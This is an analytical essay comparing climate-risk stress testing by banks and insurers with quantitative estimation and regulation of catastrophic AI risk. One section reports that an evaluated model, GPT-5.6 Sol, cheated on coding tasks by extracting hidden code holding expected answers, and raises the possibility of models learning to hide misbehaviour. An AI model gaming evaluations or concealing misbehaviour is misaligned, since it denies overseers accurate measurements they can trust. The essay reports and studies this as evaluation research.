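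But the conservative proxy also gave banks a reason to find better data. If a bank has to assume that borrowers have no insurance, its loans will look risky until it asks them. If it can use an "appropriate" national average instead, it has less reason to ask. It would probably be better to use the best available figure for each input and add one visible margin at the end, which the board and the supervisor could dispute.

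The change from "quantify" to "understand" is easier to defend. Nobody can know that a vendor's flood map is wrong by 12%, give or take 3%, until someone has compared the map with real floods. Asking for such a figure without that comparison would produce false precision about the uncertainty itself.

### Reverse stress tests

Suppose an insurer works backwards from its own failure and finds that it can lose £120 million before breaching its minimum capital requirement, and that one severe storm would cost it £70 million after reinsurance. It would survive one such storm but fail if two struck in the same year. It would also fail if one struck while a large reinsurer was unable to pay, leaving the insurer with another £60 million of claims.

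The managers can now check whether their reinsurance covers a second storm and how much they depend on one reinsurer, without needing the probability of either failure. The £120 million starting point comes from the insurer's own accounts, so it is firmer than the starting point of the actuaries' ruin scenario, which assumes a temperature at which the whole economy collapses.

Reverse stress testing doesn't show whether a route to failure is plausible, and there may be hundreds of routes. Thirteen responses to the consultation covered these tests. Some respondents valued them as a check on whether a firm had assessed its risks rigorously. Others said that a scenario in which climate change alone destroys the firm would not be informative, and that firms should instead include climate in their ordinary reverse stress tests. A flood during a recession, for instance, could cause the failure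 of a bank that would survive either one alone. Including climate in the ordinary tests is a good suggestion, and supervisors already expect banks and insurers to run them.

Hymans Robertson's *PRA finalises its expectations on how it expects banks and insurers* welcomes the decision to make climate reverse stress tests optional, on the grounds that firms should focus on developing scenarios. The note's first author led the insurance part of the draft expectations at the Bank of England, so his agreement carries some weight, although the consultancy also sells help with scenarios.

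If firms can choose whether to run reverse stress tests, a firm that wrongly believes it has little climate exposure will probably skip the test that could correct that belief. The Prudential Regulation Authority thinks these tests matter most for firms with material exposure, but also that they help a firm find out where material exposure begins. In April it had already described firms that called their climate risks immaterial on the basis of inadequate analysis.

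It is also unclear how much choice firms have. The supervisor says it expects all firms to use sensitivity analysis, but two paragraphs later it says they may use either method or both.

### The NGFS's short-term scenarios

Another way to limit false precision is to keep the numbers but shorten the horizon. Baer, Gasparini and colleagues (2023), in *All scenarios are wrong, but some are useful*, argue that different decisions need different scenarios. Planning a bank's strategy requires a central case over a long period, while a stress test requires a bad case over a short one.

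The standard long-term scenarios suit planning better. Their models calculate the cheapest route to a temperature target, so coal declines and wind power grows along smooth curves. Baer and colleagues examined the first 10 and 20 years of energy figures from one NGFS scenario that runs to 2100. Even over these shorter periods, the curves were smooth and showed nothing that would put much strain on a bank.

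The NGFS's short-term scenarios cover three to five years and include sudden shocks. Much of a bank's current loan book will still exist at the end of that period, so testing today's balance sheet is far more reasonable than it is in scenarios that run to 2050.

A short scenario can include some long-run risk, because prices depend on what investors expect. Take a seaside property that earns £5 million a year. If investors expect that income to last forever and want a 5% return, the property is worth £100 million. If they come to believe that the sea will end the income after 25 years, it is worth about £70 million. The owner loses about £30 million at once, before any income is lost. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants firms to consider such shifts, and says the loss may arrive within one to five years even if the pathway behind it covers several decades.

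Short scenarios still require someone to decide how far expectations will move, which depends on distant damage that nobody can estimate well. They also leave out slow harm that investors go on ignoring. And if every firm uses the NGFS's four narratives unchanged, they will all overlook the same possibilities outside those narratives.

### How exact a figure has to be

In decision theory, a figure only has to be precise enough to show which option is best. If the same option is best whether the figure is £50 million or £150 million, the firm can act without knowing which is right. This answers the false-precision objection better than the usual reply that scenarios are not predictions.

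A hypothetical insurer of coastal homes can keep all its coastal business, cap it by dropping the most exposed homes, or leave the coast. Over the next ten years, storms will be either mild or severe. Capping gives up a third of the profit in the mild case but avoids three-quarters of the loss in the severe case. For now, the severe loss on the full business is assumed to be £100 million.

An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result the insurer could have had in the same future. If the storms are mild, for example, leaving earns nothing and keeping earns £60 million, so the regret of leaving is £60 million.

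| Option | Result if mild (£m) | Result if severe (£m) | Regret if mild (£m) | Regret if severe (£m) | Largest regret (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | +60 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Cap | +40 | −25 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

A common rule for choosing without probabilities, called minimax regret, is to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here means capping the business.

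Now let the severe loss be an unknown amount, L. The largest regrets are:

- Keep: L
- Cap: £20 million or L ÷ 4, whichever is larger
- Leave: £60 million

Capping is better than keeping when L is above £20 million, and better than leaving when L ÷ 4 is below £60 million, or L is below £240 million. The insurer should therefore cap its business for any severe loss between £20 million and £240 million.

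That range is twelvefold, so an estimate of £70 million could be three times too high or too low without changing the choice. Writing it as "£70.4 million" would still be false precision, but it would not harm this decision. An estimate of £220 million leaves much less room for error, because if the true loss is 10% higher, the insurer should leave. The precision a firm needs depends on how close its estimate is to a point where the choice changes.

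The insurer can report that range to its board and supervisor instead of a single loss. It is easier to discuss whether the loss could plausibly exceed £240 million than whether it will be £70 million or £90 million.

However, the rule ignores how likely severe storms are. If the severe loss is £100 million, keeping the whole business earns more on average than capping it, unless the chance of severe storms is above about 21%. At a 5% chance, capping reduces average earnings by about £15 million. That is sensible if a £100 million loss would ruin the insurer, but wasteful if the insurer has £1 billion of capital.

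Minimax regret also has the odd property that removing an option the insurer would not have taken can change its choice. Suppose the severe loss is £24 million, so the insurer would choose to cap under this rule. If a new law then forbids it to leave the coast, its best severe result is the £6 million loss from capping. The largest regret from keeping falls to £18 million, while the largest regret from capping is still £20 million, so the insurer would now choose to keep.

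The reply works best for a choice among a few distinct options. It doesn't help much with setting prices, because almost any error changes the price. If an insurer overestimates its expected claims by 10%, it will charge roughly 10% too much to cover them.

### The precautionary case for acting without estimates

In *Finance, climate-change and radical uncertainty*, Chenet, Ryan-Collins and van Lerven (2021) go further and argue that supervisors should act without waiting for loss estimates. They write that a bakery can predict how many loaves it will sell tomorrow, but nobody can predict how many Europe will buy in January 2049. Climate losses are at least as hard to predict, because they depend on how governments, companies and investors react to one another.

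Advocates of a precautionary approach argue that more research may never produce usable probabilities for climate scenarios, and that waiting for them makes the eventual losses larger and partly irreversible. They also point out that regulators who want to wait don't say how much knowledge would be enough. They conclude that supervisors should choose policies that avoid very large losses in every plausible future, however likely each one is.

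Part of their case rests on the precautionary principle, as set out in the 1992 United Nations climate convention, where governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. The other part rests on what supervisors did after the 2008 financial crisis, when they limited mortgages relative to borrowers' incomes or house values without first modelling the ideal amount of mortgage lending. They watched a few simple indicators and used their judgement.

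This is a helpful precedent, but supervisors had just seen the damage reckless mortgage lending could do, and they have no similar record of an abrupt energy transition.

Chenet and colleagues suggest that banks should hold more capital against loans to carbon-intensive companies, and that supervisors could ban loans for thermal coal within a year or two. They would also reverse the burden of proof for activities that the supervisor lists as harmful. A bank would have to stop financing these activities or show that a particular loan does not reduce the chances of reaching net zero. A loan to replace a steelmaker's coal furnaces could pass that test, which is an advantage over a simple limit on lending to steel.

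The proposal is weakest in its link to financial risk. Chenet and colleagues concede that there was no strong evidence that loans to polluting companies were riskier than green ones, and that the polluting loans would become riskier only once the transition was truly under way. Their capital rule is partly meant to push the economy into that transition in an orderly way, so the extra capital would protect banks against losses that the rule itself helps to cause. That is an awkward task for a prudential supervisor, even if it may be good climate policy.

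They reply that central banks have had a broader duty to protect financial stability since 2008, and that central banks are independent so that they can take unpopular decisions. The Prudential Regulation Authority takes a narrower view of its task. Twenty respondents complained that it paid too little attention to the effect of firms' activities on the climate. It answered that its expectations are based on the safety of firms and the protection of policyholders.

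Precaution doesn't remove the need for estimates either. A sudden end to coal lending could itself cause large losses, and Chenet and colleagues accept that short-term transition risk would rise. A supervisor who prefers that risk to later climate damage needs at least a rough estimate of both. Similarly, if the coastal insurer considers only the worst result of each option, it will always leave the coast, even if the severe loss is one pound. Restricting the rule to "very large" losses avoids this, but someone then has to decide which losses count as very large.

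### Qualitative work is harder to compare, check and enforce

Disagreement between banks is easier to see when they submit numbers. The Federal Reserve could see that its banks disagreed about the same borrowers because each bank had submitted a default probability. If they had all written instead that these borrowers faced "significant transition challenges", they would have appeared to agree.

Numbers also make it easier to find mistakes. Researchers found the error in Uzbekistan's data by rerunning a published model, which they could not have done with a narrative. A narrative may avoid false precision only because its claims are too weak for anyone to disprove.

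Enforcement is also harder. A supervisor can see at once whether a firm has put a range around a figure, but has to question staff to learn whether they understand their uncertainty. A risk department can copy last year's narrative as easily as last year's spreadsheet, so the exercise can remain a formality even without the numbers.

The Prudential Regulation Authority accepted some of these drawbacks when it declined to set minimum actions for every firm, saying that this would reduce firms' freedom to respond to their own risks. It also let firms choose their own scenarios, although a few respondents had asked for reference scenarios. Supervisors can still ask a firm for evidence when it claims that a risk is immaterial, but they will find it hard to compare 50 firms' answers and identify the outliers.

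A narrative is easier to check if it ends with commitments. Hymans Robertson advises insurers to set out what information they will monitor to inform their decisions. The coastal insurer could commit in writing to cap its business if reinsurance prices rise by half, or if its reinsurers refuse to cover a second storm in the same year. At the next renewal, its supervisor can check whether either has happened and, if so, whether the insurer capped its business.

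## Estimating catastrophic AI risk: does the objection to the numbers carry over?

A bank testing its exposure to a flood knows which houses secure its loans and has records of earlier floods. Researchers who estimate catastrophic AI risk have no comparable record, because nobody has yet seen an AI system cause the kind of mass harm they worry about. Some have still begun to build quantitative models. Like a bank's flood model, these multiply a chain of estimates, so errors can compound.

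Most of this work concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Developers usually test whether an LLM has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, and add safeguards if that ability passes a threshold. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that these tests measure ability, not risk. Without an estimate of the risk, nobody can say how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the safeguard is enough.

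### How an AI risk model works

The modeller starts with a harm scenario, which specifies who attacks whom and how. For criminals who attack companies' computers, the expected annual harm is the number of criminal groups, times the attempts each group makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. The modeller estimates all four quantities twice, first for a world where criminals get no useful help from AI and then for one where they do.

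| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Harm per success | £2 million | £2 million |
| Expected harm per year | £100 million | £288 million |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the expected harm almost triples. The £188 million increase is AI's contribution, which researchers call uplift. For an AI system that does harm without a malicious user, the modeller can count deployments instead of criminal groups.

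An attack has several steps and fails if any of them fails, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each step. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did, and to give a range around each estimate. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses rather than a single figure.

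*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) takes a broader approach, borrowed from engineers who assess other dangerous technologies. Assessors search systematically for hazards, trace each one back to possible causes and forward to possible harms, and record their reasoning in a workbook. This lets critics see how assessors reached a number, but it doesn't make up for missing evidence.

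Crime statistics and case studies give the modeller some basis for the column without AI, but the column with AI is much harder to fill in. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. Experts estimate how much an attacker's chances would improve if an AI system could solve a given task. This is the same expert elicitation that the Exeter researchers used for climate damage, and it has similar weaknesses.

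### What the expert panels answered

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely criminals would be to succeed at one step of a cyberattack with help from an LLM. The researchers told the experts that criminals succeed at this step 25% of the time without an LLM. For each of five increasingly difficult puzzles, the experts then estimated the chance of success with an LLM that could solve it. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop, and the researchers dropped two of those seven because they had misunderstood what they were estimating.

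For the hardest puzzle, the final answers were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, with the gap falling between the two discussion groups. The experts in one group thought that an LLM able to solve such a puzzle would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Those in the other thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, so success at a puzzle is weak evidence of success at an attack. Members also influenced each other. One expert in the first group raised an estimate for the fourth puzzle from 40% to 55% after seeing colleagues' answers of 55% and 60%. The five answers are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five.

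The larger study of December 2025 covered nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 estimates from each of them, with ranges and reasons. Their answers varied most for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave only slightly wider ranges, which suggests that they were overconfident.

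For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an LLM simulate five different experts. On the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one. In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The researchers partly attributed this to the simulated experts replacing wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones, which lowered the average.

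Murray and colleagues tell readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers. They publish the estimates so that experts can find out where they disagree. In the earlier two-hour workshop, for example, the estimates revealed a disagreement about whether puzzles resemble real attacks, a question researchers can investigate. Numbers had the same advantage in the Federal Reserve's exercise with banks. But this benefit comes from comparing several people's estimates, so it is lost if a developer publishes only the average.

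### A trial with novices in a laboratory

An experiment can replace some of the guesswork. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to leading LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus.

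Four people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, where 1 would mean that LLMs made no difference. So few people finished that the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results, and estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

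Suppose a risk model starts with an expected harm of £100 million a year and multiplies it by that ratio. The result is between £74 million and £262 million, a factor of about 3.5, even if every other number in the model is right. At the bottom of the range, AI would make the attacker less likely to succeed.

The trial is only weak evidence that the LLMs were harmless. Participants with LLMs were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, so more of them might have finished if the trial had run longer. But the LLMs often gave wrong answers on the most technical task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

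The ratio also covers only part of what a risk model needs. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and switched off the LLMs' safety filters, so the trial can't show whether an attacker could obtain the equipment or get past the safeguards. The trial did not measure how many people want to cause harm, how much an LLM would help a trained biologist, or how much damage an attack would cause. The LLMs it tested are now more than a year old.

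The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 77 people to forecast the trial's result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for the group with LLMs was 27%, about five times the actual 5.2%. The 17 virologists on the panel were the least accurate, with a median of 40%. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, were the most accurate, at 16%.

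The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range narrowed considerably. The narrowing is encouraging, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, which could have brought their answers closer together without making them more accurate.

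An earlier panel erred in the opposite direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters considered what would happen if an LLM matched a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. The median expert thought this would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Most participants expected LLMs to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

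The experts therefore underestimated LLMs on a written test and overestimated them in a real laboratory. The later panel's median estimate was 0.3%, even though o3 had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the panels had different members and slightly different questions, but it suggests that the weakest part of these risk models is the step from a benchmark score to real harm.

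Comparisons between one panel's estimates are probably more reliable than the estimates themselves. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, but at 0.4% if there were also protection against misuse of the LLMs and checks on customers who order synthetic genetic material. An expert who overstated both figures by the same proportion would still be right that these safeguards remove about two-thirds of the risk.

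### A score of 11 hours or 270 hours

In June 2026 the testing organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

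GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

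The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the interval of 5 to 40 hours around METR's usual measure includes neither of the other two estimates. An interval like this allows for chance variation in the results, but not for the possibility that another scoring rule is better. A margin of error around the old NGFS damage function would have misled its users for the same reason.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. This is a sensible way to handle a bad measurement, but outsiders have to take some of it on trust because OpenAI supplied the other scores, reviewed METR's post before publication, and had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change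 its conclusions.

Even an exact time horizon would not measure risk, because it doesn't show who would misuse the model or what damage they would do. A model that can do a long coding task may be useless for another part of an attack. METR also focused on what the model could do, and paid less attention to whether it tends to pursue goals its developers don't want.

The cheating is some evidence about those tendencies, though it is hard to interpret. METR found it mildly reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misbehaviour, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. A bank that records fewer defaults can usually assume that its loans have become safer, but an AI developer that records fewer incidents can't be as sure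 that its model has.

### The dispute over probabilities of catastrophe

The panels and trials above deal with particular kinds of harm, but much of the public debate is about a single number, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such numbers at all.

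They ask how a forecaster could justify the number to a sceptic. A car insurer can point to the past accidents of similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that a trend line based on deaths from AI so far would probably give a tiny risk, and would not account for the future technology that people are worried about. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one hit the Earth, because they have physics and a record of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

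The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement. In a 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts gave figures between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is also weak evidence that their estimates of rare disasters are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who gives the same forecasts except that they never go below 1%. If the true chance of some disaster is one in a million, the rival overstates it by a factor of 10,000. But such errors hardly affect the rival's average score. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the perfect forecaster is better.

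Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a government owes people reasons for restricting what they may do, and that a forecaster's opinion is a poor reason. They would accept forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as an AI system's score on a benchmark, and they favour measuring how people perform their jobs with AI help. The novice trial is close to that kind of measurement.

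In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, defends the forecasters. She points out that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and readers will disagree about what that means. She also values changes in a forecast over time. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion.

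The Ukraine example shows that crowds can forecast wars a few weeks ahead, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny. Hickman's point about vagueness is stronger, and a slip in her essay illustrates it. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the person had only said "very unlikely".

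Aryeh Englander makes a different reply in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. He argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and he thinks, rightly, that those policies should also help if the risk is high. A policy that helps in either case can be justified without a probability, just as the coastal insurer could cap its business without knowing the exact storm loss. But if a burdensome measure is only worthwhile when the risk is high, somebody still has to judge how high it is.

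Risk modellers can partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor. By splitting a scenario into parts, they can use past data for some of them, such as how often criminals attack small companies, and show which parts are guesses. This works fairly well for ransomware but much less well for extinction, where almost every part is a guess. The mass harms that concern lawmakers lie somewhere in between.

Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks part of the trouble is asking for a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, he imagines a die with three visible faces, one of which has a star, and three hidden ones. The visible faces suggest a one-in-three chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. A single probability doesn't show this range, which comes from ignorance about the hidden faces.

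Lohn would therefore ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, and how much they don't know. He applies this to a study in which sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. Nobody asked either group these questions, so the divisions in the table are hypothetical. The probability is the evidence for a catastrophe as a share of all the evidence.

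| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Worried | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

On these figures, the two groups see equally little evidence for a catastrophe. Their estimates differ 250-fold because the sceptics think they have good evidence against one. The worried group's 25% is also extremely sensitive to small changes in evidence. If its evidence against a catastrophe fell from 0.15% to 0.05%, its probability would rise to 50%, although the group would still know almost nothing.

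This is a good way to expose false precision, but it doesn't produce better estimates. Lohn admits that experts would be guessing these figures too, and that different rules for combining their answers can give very different results. He recommends the questions mainly because they make people say how much they don't know.

### How AI differs from climate

Climate loss estimates start from agreed physics, and the worst disputes begin only when economists convert warming into lost output. AI risk models have no such foundation. They use benchmark scores where climate estimates use temperatures, and experts disagree about what a score means even when they accept that it is correct.

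AI also has no standard scenarios like those of the NGFS. Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios from many more combinations of attacker, target and method, and another team could reasonably choose nine others. In the 2025 pilot, the experts kept asking how well the victim was defended and how long the criminals had. A shared scenario would settle such questions and make different developers' results easier to compare, but any mistakes in it would carry over into the estimates based on it, as happened with the NGFS damage function.

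Even describing a world without precautions is hard. Climate modellers can describe a future with no climate policy, although they argue about how likely it is. AI risk modellers can't leave out safety work in the same way, because no clear line separates it from ordinary product development. As a reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, AI companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions.

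AI systems also change much faster than the climate. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 20% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the benchmarks in the cyber study. By October its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 55%. An estimate of how much AI adds to cybercrime may therefore be out of date before anyone has reviewed it, whereas an estimate of flood damage in 2050 may still be useful in five years.

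Researchers can check some AI estimates far sooner than climate estimates. A bank must wait decades to check its predicted losses from a hurricane in 2050, while the forecasters who expected 27% of novices to succeed learned within months that only 5.2% did. Cyberattacks are also frequent enough for statistics, although attackers publish little and many victims don't report attacks. So the false-precision objection applies fully to a probability of extinction, which no test can correct, but less to an estimate of how much a particular system helps a particular kind of attacker.

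A small trial can correct only large errors in a forecast. After the novice trial, the forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of the LLM group would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models. By the usual formula, a trial would need around 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling 7% from 5%. If the LLMs had improved enough to raise the success rate from 5% to 25%, about 50 people in each group would be enough. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters would roughly double their estimate of the outbreak risk after a result like that. An affordable trial can therefore detect a change large enough to alarm forecasters, though not a small one.

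## Required AI risk assessments: do the compliance and mandate objections carry over?

Legislators in Europe and the United States already require developers of the most capable AI systems to assess the risk of catastrophe, although nobody can yet estimate it well. The American laws avoid this problem by requiring developers to describe and follow their own method of assessing risk, without requiring an estimate. The EU does require estimates, but accepts them in words instead of numbers.

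### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. These are roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet this requirement. The Code is voluntary, as Georgetown University's CSET explains, but a developer that doesn't sign it must comply with the Act in some other way.

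A signatory must follow steps much like those in a bank's climate exercise. It lists the risks from its model, which must include cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It writes scenarios for each risk, deciding for itself how many to write and how detailed to make them. It then models each risk and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Finally, it compares the results, plus a safety margin, with criteria it set beforehand, and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

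The estimates don't have to be numbers. The Code gives "moderate" as an example of a valid risk score. The British supervisor's revised expectations for banks also let firms use words where figures would be spurious.

Some other parts of the Code are more exact. For the main risks, a developer must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the next tier, as either a range of dates or a probability distribution. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these developers, can compare that forecast with events within a few years.

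### What the American states require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder with no meaningful human oversight.

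A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing its approach to risk thresholds, safeguards and outside testing. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also report to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months, on any assessment of the risks from using its own models internally. The law doesn't require a scenario, a probability or an estimate of damage. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year.

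New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it write further rules. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A repeat violation can cost $3 million.

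Illinois's SB 315 follows the same model but adds an annual independent audit from 2028, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Again, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| Rules | Scenarios | Probability and severity | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | Enforcement |
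|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Required of signatories | Required, but words are enough | The developer, using criteria set beforehand | AI Office of the European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Not required | Not required | The developer, under its own framework | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | Not required | The developer, under its own framework | Attorney General; the new office for missing or false registrations |
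| Illinois SB 315 | Not required | Not required | The developer, under its own framework | Attorney General |

The American definition of catastrophic risk concentrates on rare, enormous events, for which almost every number is a guess, and leaves out some of the harm that researchers can estimate best. Murray and colleagues, for example, studied ransomware attacks on small companies. Criminals direct those attacks, so the AI system isn't acting without human oversight, and the losses come from many separate incidents. They could total billions of dollars a year and still not count as a catastrophic risk under these laws.

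### Legislators named the risk

Banks can object that supervisors only infer a climate mandate from their general duty to keep firms sound. AI developers cannot make the same objection, because California's legislature defined catastrophic risk and required developers to assess it, and EU legislators did much the same for systemic risk.

The American laws attach no number to "material". Most people would call a 1% yearly chance of 60 deaths material and a one-in-a-billion chance immaterial, but a developer and an Attorney General could still disagree about many of the risks in between. A New York bill introduced in May 2026, also called *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would require the new office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Officials would then have to decide what level is unreasonable,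 and developers could object that this is making policy, although the legislature would have instructed the officials to do it.

A stronger complaint is that officials have too little power. SB 53 followed a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and an analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "very light-touch". The Attorney General can punish a developer for a missing report, a misleading statement or a breach of its own framework. But SB 53 gives the Attorney General no way to stop a developer from releasing a very dangerous model if the developer reports the danger honestly and its framework allows the release.

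### AI stress tests for banks

The mandate objection is harder to dismiss when financial supervisors study AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave, to run AI-specific stress tests. The tests would help firms prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the committee had noted that neither authority ran AI-specific stress tests for cyberattacks or markets. The authorities were free to refuse because the committee can't impose legal obligations, as HFW's *AI in financial services* notes.

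The Bank partly agreed. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, called stress testing and scenario analysis valuable tools for understanding AI but didn't promise a separate AI stress test. The Bank is instead analysing scenarios of how AI might affect the economy and markets, so that its general stress tests cover a wide enough range of outcomes. It is also adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and working with foreign authorities to simulate whether AI trading agents might all sell at once and deepen a crash.

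This work fits comfortably within a prudential mandate. Breeden bases it on the Bank's statutory objectives, and the dangers she describes are financial. AI companies are borrowing more, so a fall in their share prices could hurt lenders. Investors who have lent to software companies could lose money if AI makes the software obsolete. These losses could occur even within John Cochrane's five-year horizon.

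The objection would apply again if a supervisor used the tests to control AI development. Suppose an AI company repays its loans reliably but takes little care over biological weapons. A supervisor who told banks to stop lending to it might protect the public, but the order would have little to do with the banks' soundness.

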